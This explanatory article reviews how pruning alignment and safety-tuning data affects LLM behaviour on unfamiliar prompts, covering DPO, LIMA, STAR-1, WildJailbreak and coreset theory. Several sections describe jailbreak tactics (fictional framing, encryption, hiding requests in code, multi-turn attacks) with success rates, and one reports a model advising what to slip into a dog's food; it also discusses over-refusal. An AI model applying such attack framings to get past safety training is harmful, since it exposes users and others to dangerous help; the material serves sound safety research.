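# How pruning alignment data changes behaviour under distribution shift

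## What alignment data is, and what it means to prune it

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. During pretraining the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. By the end it can continue a passage fluently, but it does not reliably follow instructions or turn down dangerous requests. Developers teach those habits afterwards with a much smaller collection of examples, the alignment data. Pruning alignment data means training on a chosen part of that collection and discarding the rest. (The word has an unrelated use in machine learning, the deletion of a model's weights.)

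### Three kinds of alignment data

A demonstration is a prompt with one good response for the model to imitate. The prompt might ask for a reminder to a client about an unpaid invoice, and the response would be a clear, polite email. Training on demonstrations, called supervised fine-tuning, makes each word of the good response more probable given the prompt.

A preference pair has one prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better. For the invoice prompt, the pair might contain the polite email and one that threatens the client. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

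A safety-tuning example pairs a safety-related prompt with the response the developer wants. The prompt might ask how to read another person's private messages without their knowledge, and the response would decline and explain why. Developers write these examples both as demonstrations and as preference pairs. Some safety datasets also contain harmless prompts with full answers, so the model does not learn to refuse everything that sounds dangerous.

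*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on 2,268,468 demonstrations, of which three safety datasets supplied 89,642, or about 4%. The next training stage used 200,000 preference pairs, and about 6% of the prompts came from the same three datasets. The developers took every preferred response from a large model and every rejected one from a much smaller model, so the label depends on which model wrote the response.

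### How a preference pair changes a model

The older way to use preference pairs is to train a separate reward model that scores responses, and then to train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without both steps. It measures how much more or less probable each response has become, compares the two responses in a pair, and minimizes a loss based on the difference:

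$$s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$$m=\beta\,\bigl[s(y_w)-s(y_l)\bigr]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\sigma(m)\bigr]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$.
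- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the same model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
- $s(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of response $y$ relative to the reference, and is positive if the response has become more probable.
- $m$ is the margin by which the preferred response has gained on the rejected one, scaled by $\beta$.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may move from the reference.
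- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

The loss is derived from the reinforcement-learning objective it replaces, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference. If $\pi$ is the exact solution, the reward of a response equals $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma$(reward of $y_w$ − reward of $y_l$). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels, and the probability can be written using only the language model and the reference. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

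At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. A pair with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and a pair with a margin of −2 has a loss of 2.13. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is about 0.12 for the first pair and 0.88 for the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect, and pruning them should change the result little. A pair with the wrong label has a large effect in the wrong direction for as long as the model orders the two responses correctly.

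The average also runs only over pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. If pruning removes every pair on some topic, no term in the loss concerns that topic, and the model's behaviour on it depends on how training on the remaining pairs generalises.

### Pruning and the reasons for it

Pruning replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with a subset $S$, and the keep ratio is the share of examples that remain, $|S|/|\mathcal{D}|$. Published keep ratios vary widely. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned models on 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75% of their datasets. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, kept the easier half of one large preference dataset. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, took 1,200 prompts from a safety dataset of about 19,000, a keep ratio near 6%. The ratio alone can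 mislead, because 1% of a dataset with 262,000 examples is 2,620, more than the 2,400 in Li, Yu and colleagues' finished dataset.

The most obvious reason to prune is to save training compute. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on their 2,400 examples in 0.99 GPU-hours. They give a figure of 289.2 GPU-hours for training on WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset with 262,000 examples, using that dataset's own pipeline. But selecting examples also takes compute. Li and colleagues' method needs about 11 milliseconds per example, or a few minutes for 19,000 prompts. Gao and colleagues first train six models on half the data each, the equivalent of three full training runs, before they start the final one. And where safety examples make up only 4% of the demonstrations, as in *Olmo 3*, pruning them saves little of the total compute. The savings seem to matter most for developers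 who retrain often or who add safety data to a finished model.

Label noise is a second reason to prune. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) treats a preference dataset as a mixture of reliable and unreliable pairs. An unreliable pair may have a poor prompt, poor responses or a label that marks the worse response as better. Cleaning means finding the unreliable pairs and either removing them or flipping their labels. The paper compares 13 cleaning methods, and removal usually did better than flipping. In one test, on a safety-related preference dataset, six public reward models voted on each pair. Removing the pairs that a majority judged wrong raised the average score of the trained model's responses from 6.3 to 8.5, while flipping their labels lowered it to 3.2. The voting rule also mattered a great deal, because removing only the pairs that all six models judged wrong lowered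 the score to 3.3. These scores come from a reward model and do not measure resistance to attack.

Developers also prune to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, in which a small amount of safety data made models much safer but more than about 2,000 examples increased over-refusal. Developers can counter this by cutting refusals from the training data or by adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with proper answers. Li and colleagues did both, so their main result does not isolate the effect of pruning.

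Rules for choosing which examples to keep fall into four families. Quality rules keep the examples that a person or a strong model rates highest. The safety dataset STAR-1, for instance, consists of the 1,000 examples that GPT-4o scored highest. Difficulty rules rank examples by a measure such as a model's loss on them and keep one end of the ranking, though researchers disagree about which end. Coverage rules choose a subset that spans as many kinds of example as possible, for instance by clustering similar examples and taking one from each cluster. Influence rules keep the examples whose effect on the model's weights most resembles that of examples from a target task. Because they need these target examples, influence rules are hard to use against attacks that nobody has written down yet.

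Researchers test whether any such rule is better than chance by comparing the subset it selects with a random subset of the same size, called a size-matched random control. Without that control, they couldn't tell whether a good result came from the smaller size alone.

### What counts as an unfamiliar prompt

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives later. For an aligned model, it can take several forms. Suppose the training pool contains plain requests for ways to secretly read someone's private messages, each paired with a refusal, and the model is then tested on five prompts.

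| Test prompt | What differs from the pool | Good response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same request, stated plainly | Almost nothing | Refuse |
| A plain request for help with forging a prescription | Topic | Refuse |
| The message-reading request in slang, in euphemisms or in another language | Wording | Refuse |
| The message-reading request presented as part of a story, a role-play or a research project | Frame | Refuse |
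| A question about how to tell whether someone is reading one's own messages | Intent, while much of the vocabulary stays the same | Answer |

The first prompt and the forgery request are both plain harmful prompts, though the forgery request is on a new topic. The fourth is an adversarial prompt, or jailbreak. The last is a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one.

Researchers build jailbreaks in different ways, and this affects what a test measures. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a jailbreak adds text around a request without changing the request itself, so the request stays equally harmful and only its framing changes. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, used language models to rewrite each plain request with two to seven tactics collected from real conversations with chatbots. Rewriting can change the request's wording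 as well as its framing, which makes a failure harder to trace to one cause.

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones also come in two sorts. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on another open training recipe, describes XSTest, a common test set, as having 250 safe prompts with vocabulary similar to that of unsafe ones. WildJailbreak includes harmless questions with the elaborate framing of a jailbreak. A model might handle the first sort well and still refuse the second.

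Whether a prompt is "out of distribution" depends on the training pool. A jailbreak benchmark can look unusual yet resemble a model's training data because both came from the same source. Jiang and colleagues call their own held-out test sets "in-domain". *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its training attacks from WildJailbreak's training split. It likewise labels the test split in-distribution, and tests generalization with two attack methods absent from training. Some results tables don't mark this distinction. In *Tulu 3*, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.7 on the WildJailbreak test after supervised fine-tuning, against 50.7 to 65.6 for three similar models from other developers. Its training data included nearly 50,000 WildJailbreak examples, which may explain some of that lead.

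Deleting duplicates still leaves test prompts that come from the same source as the training data. The *Olmo 3* developers filter out training examples that share too many eight-word sequences with a test prompt, which catches copies but not fresh prompts from the same generator. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied what remains after overlapping test prompts are dropped. They fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two collections of safety data, only one of which included WildJailbreak, and compared how often each prompt got past the model. The per-prompt rates under the two collections correlated at 0.82 on human-written jailbreaks from another benchmark, HarmBench, but at only 0.39 on WildJailbreak's test prompts. The source of the safety data therefore strongly affected which WildJailbreak prompts worked. Training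 on WildJailbreak did not make the models safer, though. Across all the jailbreaks, models trained with it failed to refuse 49% of the time, compared with 25% for models trained without it.

After pruning, distribution shift is defined relative to the subset, so the same test set can be a shift for a model trained on the subset but not for one trained on the full dataset. For example, if the full dataset has forty examples about forged prescriptions and the subset has none, a prompt about forging a prescription is out of distribution only for the model trained on the subset.

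### How researchers score the models

Attack success rate, which Li and colleagues call the unsafe rate, is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response. On two of their benchmarks, they report it separately for plain and jailbreak prompts, which shows whether a subset protects against only one kind. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Some papers therefore combine the two. Li and colleagues subtract each average rate from 100% and take the harmonic mean of the results, which they call F1.

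An automatic judge, usually another language model, labels responses as unsafe or as refusals, and these labels are sometimes wrong. Chang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found that only about 53% of the responses it marked as non-refusals were actually non-refusals. Some papers also count every non-refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless to the attacker. Comparisons within one paper, using the same judge, are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

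### The question

There are two views on whether a model trained on pruned alignment data still behaves well on prompts unlike those used to train and test it. One is that it does, because a small, clean and varied set is enough to teach general habits of helping and refusing. The other is that pruning discards the uncommon examples that protect a model in uncommon situations, and that familiar tests will not show the loss. This second view is mostly a worry drawn from other fields rather than a position that researchers openly hold. Pandia and colleagues, for example, trace it to computer vision, where a different Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that training only on difficult examples failed catastrophically when only a small share of the data was kept, which they attributed to poor coverage.

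## The case that a small curated set is enough

The case for small alignment datasets rests on what a model already learns in pretraining. Its training text included laws, crime reports, arguments about ethics and many polite refusals, so it can probably tell a request to forge a prescription from a request to renew one, though it doesn't reliably act on the difference. If so, alignment only has to determine which of many possible ways of responding the model uses by default, and a thousand good examples may be enough. The new default should also carry over to unfamiliar prompts, because it draws on an understanding of harm from pretraining, which covered far more situations than any alignment dataset does. Pruning would then lose almost nothing, since most of a large dataset repeats what the model has already learned.

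There is good evidence that few examples are enough on familiar prompts. The evidence that the behaviour carries over is much thinner.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the best-known statement of this view in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches it which formats to use when it interacts with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the prompts as much as they could and kept the responses to one style.

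Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

Zhou and colleagues tried to explain the result with smaller experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average helpfulness grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Two thousand varied Stack Exchange examples worked better than two thousand wikiHow examples, whose prompts were all "how to" questions. The grade stayed flat when the sample of filtered Stack Exchange data was increased up to sixteenfold. In pruning terms, a random sixteenth of the data was as good as the whole. But this last experiment measured helpfulness on ordinary prompts, with ChatGPT as the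 judge.

*LIMA* also contains a small test of distribution shift. The researchers graded 50 responses by hand, 43 of them to prompts whose format resembled something in the training set. They added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the remaining 7, and the model failed on 4 of these 20, compared with 6 of the original 50. These samples are too small to tell whether the underlying failure rates are similar or quite different.

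Conversation was a harder shift, because the training set contained no dialogues. In 6 of 10 conversations, the model stopped following the prompt within three turns. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set cut the failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, since 30 dialogues could hardly have taught the skill from nothing. That seems right, but the result also shows how much can depend on a few examples. A thousand carefully chosen demonstrations had not made the model reliable on a very common kind of input, and a pruning rule that dropped those 30 dialogues would presumably bring the failures back.

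Safety was a minor part of this work, and 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model declining a request in whole or in part. After training, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. When a prompt asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The paper also acknowledges that an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak response.

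In a later, less favourable test, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the LIMA data and gave them plain harmful questions from the AdvBench benchmark (*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*). The 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 84% of the time, up from 66% before fine-tuning. A small set that mostly teaches helpfulness can apparently make a model more willing to help with any request, including harmful ones. The case for small sets therefore needs to rest on sets that contain enough safety examples.

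### How many safety examples are enough

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations into 20,000 general ones and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially without hurting performance on standard benchmarks. With 2,000, the models also refused many harmless prompts.

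Bianchi and colleagues picked the safety prompts at random from a larger collection, so this is evidence for small sets rather than for clever selection. It is also little evidence about jailbreaks, because they tested only direct requests. They expected expert attackers to find ways around the training.

They tested one mild shift in wording. They rewrote the original safety prompts, which were questions such as "How do I break into a house?", as instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. This suggests that refusal depends partly on the grammar of the training prompts, not only on an understanding of harm. The fix was easy, though, and required more varied prompts rather than a bigger dataset, since a half-and-half mix did better than questions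 alone.

### Whether refusal is a matter of style

The superficial alignment hypothesis seems to predict that performance will level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked this on tasks with objective answers, including mathematics, coding and questions that take several steps to answer. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, and sorted the mistakes on two of the tasks by type. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples. Reasoning mistakes kept falling, and overall accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

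$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this law, more data always helps, so pruning always reduces accuracy. Halving the dataset multiplies accuracy by $2^{-1/b}$.

They also compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, preferred the LIMA model's answers 84% of the time. This weakens the original evidence, which consisted mostly of such preferences.

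Raghavendra and colleagues did not test refusal, so what their result implies for it depends on whether refusal is more like formatting or reasoning. Declining a plain harmful request looks like formatting, because the harm is obvious and the response is nearly a stock phrase. Declining a jailbreak looks more like reasoning, because the model may first have to work out what request is hidden in a story or a piece of code. If the analogy holds, a heavily pruned safety set would match the full one on plain prompts but fall short on adversarial ones. This is a conjecture based on results from mathematics.

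The claim about plain prompts has some direct support. Chen and colleagues trained only the final layer of a base Llama 2 model, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next word, to imitate the fully aligned chat version. This cut harmful answers on AdvBench from 66% to zero, the same as the chat version. On mathematics it recovered only 58% of the gain from full alignment, averaged over two model sizes. The safety test was easy because it included no jailbreaks and some of the training questions also came from AdvBench. The trained layer also imitated a model that had already been extensively aligned. The experiment therefore shows that a shallow change is enough to make a model refuse plain requests, but leaves open how many examples a developer needs to produce that change from scratch.

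Shallow alignment may itself be a weakness. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) builds on work by Qi and colleagues, who found that training can often induce refusals by changing mainly the first few words of a response. They argued that this leaves models open to several kinds of attack. An attacker who gets the model past those first words may meet little further resistance. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but does not establish that training after pretraining changes only style.

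### The hypothesis restated as program length

Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms like "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that researchers can estimate, the length of the shortest program that makes a given model good at a task:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

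$$\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\bigl[S(x,P_\theta(x))\bigr]$$

- $T$ is the task and $\delta$ is the score that the program must reach.
- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the pretrained model, which the program $P$ can use for free.
- $p$ is the distribution of test inputs, and $S$ grades each output.

The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex without a pretrained model need only a short program with access to one. The experiments support this. Pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the school mathematics problems, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%.

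This also gives an answer to Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can reach a high score even if the highest possible score requires far more information, so continued improvement with more data doesn't refute the hypothesis. That reply is fair for mathematics but less reassuring for safety, where the last few per cent matter a great deal because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

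Under this definition, the hypothesis also has little to do with distribution shift, because the score is an average over one fixed distribution. Suppose that 99% of the test prompts are plain and 1% are jailbreaks. A program that refuses every plain prompt and complies with every jailbreak scores 99%. If the share of jailbreaks rises to half, that counts as a different task, and the same program scores 50% on it. The theory puts no limit on how much longer a good program for the new task would be. A short program also doesn't imply a small dataset. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the procedure that found it, so a compact set of extra weights may have taken many examples to produce. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusal.

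### STAR-1: from 529,816 instructions to 1,000

The most developed attempt to apply "less is more" to safety is *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Wang, Tu and colleagues began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources. They removed near-duplicates, which they found by comparing word sequences, vocabulary and overall meaning, and instructions that were too close to a test prompt. That left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each instruction, with the safety policy for that instruction's category in its prompt.

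GPT-4o then rated each result from 0 to 10 on whether it was safe, whether it used only the relevant policy rules and whether the reasoning was sound. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. To cut these to 1,000 without losing variety, the researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest discard value $d=uv$, where $u$ is the share of the current dataset from the example's source and $v$ is the share in its category. If either share is below average, the value is zero. For example, if a source supplies 30% of the data and a category 20%, both above average, an example from both has a value of 0.06. An example from a source that supplies only 1%, which is below average, has a value of zero whatever its category, so examples with positive values are removed before it.

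The final set keeps 2.4% of the deduplicated pool. However, the balancing step came only after the quality filter had removed 94% of the pool without accounting for coverage, and the categories describe topics of harm rather than ways of wording an attack. The filter may also have favoured easy examples, since DeepSeek-R1 was probably more likely to write a flawless response to a prompt that was easy to judge.

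Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the 1,000 examples and measured the safety rate, the share of responses that an automatic judge classified as safe. StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors contain plain harmful prompts, WildChat contains toxic requests from real users, and the WildJailbreak test contains adversarial prompts. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

| Model size | StrongREJECT | JBB-Behaviors | WildChat | WildJailbreak |
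| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 18.2 → 93.3 | 19.0 → 96.0 | 52.7 → 87.0 | 53.2 → 84.8 |
| 7B | 36.1 → 99.0 | 37.0 → 98.0 | 58.4 → 88.4 | 50.0 → 87.6 |
| 8B | 59.1 → 100.0 | 42.0 → 99.0 | 68.4 → 86.8 | 53.2 → 92.8 |
| 14B | 68.4 → 100.0 | 52.0 → 99.0 | 77.6 → 90.5 | 60.0 → 92.8 |
| 32B | 74.1 → 100.0 | 61.0 → 99.0 | 80.0 → 91.6 | 58.4 → 93.6 |

These are large gains from a thousand examples, and training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. The gains extend to adversarial prompts, but WildJailbreak was also the largest of the 18 sources, with about 261,000 of the original instructions. Even with near-copies of the test prompts removed, the last column may therefore overstate how well the models would handle a new kind of attack.

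### Which part of the result comes from pruning

A second group of runs compared training sets on the two smallest models. The medium subset of STAR-1 has 1,000 examples from the same pool, with an average rating of 7.7. SafeChain is an earlier safety dataset of 40,000 examples with chains of thought, and its smaller version is a random sample of 1,000 of those examples.

| Training set | StrongREJECT, 1.5B | StrongREJECT, 7B | WildJailbreak, 1.5B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
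| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 63.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| STAR-1 pool, medium 1,000 | 72.8 | 93.3 | 70.4 | 74.0 |
| STAR-1 pool, top 1,000 | 93.3 | 99.0 | 84.8 | 87.6 |

The top-rated examples clearly beat the same number of medium-rated ones. On the 7B model, the gap is 5.7 points on StrongREJECT's plain prompts and 13.6 on WildJailbreak's adversarial ones, so testing only plain prompts would have hidden most of the benefit. On the 1.5B model, which still found plain prompts difficult, the gap was larger on StrongREJECT. Quality therefore matters for adversarial prompts too, which supports careful curation.

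Wang and colleagues don't show that discarding the other 39,961 examples was harmless, because they report no model trained on the whole pool. They also report none trained on a random 1,000 examples from it. The medium subset can't substitute for a random one, because a random subset would have the pool's average rating, which may be higher or lower than 7.7. The paper doesn't mention balancing the medium subset by source and category, so some of the gap could come from coverage rather than the ratings.

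SafeChain provides the only comparison here between a full dataset and a random subset of it. Using all 40,000 examples instead of 1,000 raised the WildJailbreak safety rate by 5.6 points on the 7B model and lowered it by 2.8 points on the 1.5B model. The test has only 250 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and neither difference is convincing. Discarding 97.5% of SafeChain seems to have done little harm, but the full dataset gave little protection in the first place, since about 30% of adversarial prompts still got an unsafe response. The top 1,000 examples from STAR-1 also beat all of SafeChain by a wide margin, but the two datasets differ in their responses and selection as well as in size, so this comparison can't show that smaller is better.

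### STAR-1 on attacks from other sources

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, trained the same 14B model on STAR-1 as a baseline and tested it on attacks that STAR-1's developers had not used. The trained model's safety rate was 98.6% on plain harmful prompts. Across six jailbreak benchmarks it averaged 56.6%, up from 21.9% before training, and results varied widely by attack. The model was safe on 99.8% of prompts that wrap a request in layers of imagined scenes, but on only 28.7% of those that hide it in a program's data structures and 24.4% of those that encrypt it. Qwen3-14B, a newer base model of the same size, showed a similar gap, with 99.6% on plain prompts and 62.5% on jailbreaks.

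Wu and colleagues found a rate of 73.3% on WildJailbreak alone, compared with the 92.8% Wang and colleagues had found. The two groups used different judges and samples of the test, but the gap between plain and adversarial prompts appears within each study.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained three Qwen3 models on STAR-1 and found a similar pattern. Fewer than 1% of responses to StrongREJECT were unsafe, compared with 13 to 20% on WildJailbreak and 23 to 38% on attacks that a second language model had refined by trial and error. But 17 to 18% were unsafe on Sorry-bench, another set of plain harmful prompts, so a near-perfect score on one such set doesn't guarantee safe responses to another.

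None of this shows that pruning caused the failures, because a model trained on all 40,961 examples might fail on the same attacks. Some evidence also suggests that the models have the knowledge they need. Mao and colleagues examined unsafe responses that reasoning models without extra safety training gave to WildJailbreak prompts. In nearly 80% of these responses, the model identified the harm in its chain of thought but then generated a reason to answer anyway.

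Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeKey*, found something similar after safety training. They fine-tuned an 8B model on STAR-1 plus 915 harmless requests and collected 148 cases where a jailbreak had succeeded. In each, the model had begun by restating the request in its own words. Shown only that restatement, the same model judged the request unsafe 80% of the time. (Every one of the 148 requests was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.)

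This fits the premise that pretraining supplies the understanding. The problem is the further assumption that a small set of examples will connect that understanding to refusal on every kind of prompt. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues strengthened the connection by adding two objectives while keeping the same training examples. One trains the model's internal state to predict whether a request is safe, and the other makes the model choose its next step from its own restatement alone. Harmful responses to WildJailbreak fell from 27.6% to 18.0%, so the number of examples was not the only limit. On attacks spread over several turns, the rate was 42.7% before any safety training, 48.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9% with the added objectives.

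## The case that pruning removes protection against unfamiliar prompts

Most of the evidence for small alignment datasets is averages, such as a mean helpfulness grade or the share of safe responses across a benchmark. The case against pruning is that an average can stay the same while a model gets much worse at one uncommon kind of prompt. Most of the evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from image classifiers.

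### What a coreset guarantees

The most precise promises about training on a subset come from the theory of coresets. A coreset is a small subset, usually with a weight on each example, that can stand in for the full dataset. Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2017), in *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning*, define it for problems where the cost of a solution is a sum over examples. A subset $C$ is an $\varepsilon$-coreset of the dataset $X$ if, for every candidate solution $Q$,

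$$|\operatorname{cost}(X,Q)-\operatorname{cost}(C,Q)|\le\varepsilon\,\operatorname{cost}(X,Q)$$

For a language model, $Q$ would be one setting of the weights and the cost would be the total loss. A developer could then measure any model's loss on the subset and get an answer within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its loss on the full data. For $\varepsilon$ below 1/3, it follows that the best solution for the subset, $Q_C^*$, is nearly as good on the full dataset as the best solution for the full dataset, $Q_X^*$:

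$$\operatorname{cost}(X,Q_C^*)\le(1+3\varepsilon)\operatorname{cost}(X,Q_X^*)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, training on the subset raises the total loss by at most 15%. Recent work such as *Approximation Preserving Coresets* (2026) still states its results as a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ on the total cost.

Coreset theory does account for rare examples. Bachem and colleagues describe a dataset of $n$ points on a line, all at 0 except one at 1, and a solution with a single cluster centre at 0. The point at 1 contributes the entire cost. If $n$ is 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 misses that point about 90% of the time, and the cost on the sample is then zero. The standard fix is to calculate the largest share of the total cost that each point could contribute under any solution, and to sample points with larger shares more often. Sampled points that were more likely to be chosen then get smaller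 weights. This keeps influential rare points in the subset, but the guarantee for the final solution still covers only the total cost.

Deep learning lacks even this guarantee. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, note that a neural network's loss is non-convex, which makes the theoretical guarantees weak and the methods less effective in practice. Assuming that a pruned alignment dataset satisfies the guarantee therefore favours the case for pruning.

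### From a good average to a bad group

Suppose that a group of prompts makes up a share $p$ of the data. A model fails on a fraction $r_G$ of the group and a fraction $r_{\text{rest}}$ of everything else, so its average failure rate is

$$r=p\,r_G+(1-p)\,r_{\text{rest}}$$

Since $r_{\text{rest}}$ can't be negative, $p\,r_G$ can't exceed $r$, and therefore

$$r_G\le\min\left(1,\frac{r}{p}\right)$$

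The group's failure rate reaches this limit when all of the model's failures fall inside the group. If the model's average failure rate is 1%, it can fail on at most 10% of the prompts in a group with a 10% share, and at most 50% in a group with a 2% share. In a group with a 1% share, it can fail on every prompt.

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 harmful prompts hide the request in fiction. A model trained on the full dataset gives 100 unsafe responses, including one to a fictional prompt. A model trained on a pruned dataset also gives 100 unsafe responses, one to each fictional prompt. Both models have an average failure rate of 1%. If the cost function counts failures, both have a total cost of 100, so a bound on the total cannot distinguish them.

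The difference matters once the mix of prompts changes. If the group's share rises from $p$ to $q$, the average failure rate becomes $q\,r_G+(1-q)\,r_{\text{rest}}$. The full-data model fails on 1% of fictional prompts and 1% of the others, so its rate stays at 1% for any mix. The pruned model fails on every fictional prompt and no others, so its rate is $q$. On a storytelling service where 30% of harmful prompts are fictional, it fails on 30% of harmful prompts. If an attacker finds the weakness and sends only fictional prompts, it fails every time.

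Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, consider every possible mix of a fixed set of groups. Average performance on a mix is weighted by each group's share, so it is worst when the mix contains only the worst group. Their Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training photographs of water birds and land birds, and only 56 of them, about 1.2%, show a water bird against a land background. A standard network classified 97.3% of test images correctly but only 60.0% in its worst group. The 2.7% average error is larger than the smallest group's 1.2% share, so the average alone could not rule out complete failure on that group.

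Nobody had pruned this dataset. A network can perform badly on rare groups even when all of their examples are in the training data, and this one had classified every training photograph correctly, including the 56.

### Why a rare case can depend on one example

The ratio $r/p$ is only an upper limit. How close a pruned model comes to it depends on how much of the model's behaviour on a rare group comes from that group's own few training examples. The long-tail argument gives a reason to expect that much of it does.

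*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles against many backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset contains many examples that are the only one from their subpopulation. The key assumption is that a learning algorithm may be unable to predict accurately on a subpopulation until it has seen one of its members.

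The value of fitting a lone example depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the frequency is around $1/n$, new data will probably contain similar cases, and fitting the example improves accuracy on them. If the subpopulation is far rarer, fitting the example barely improves accuracy. One example can't distinguish the two situations, so an algorithm has to fit all lone examples, outliers included, to benefit from the useful ones. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

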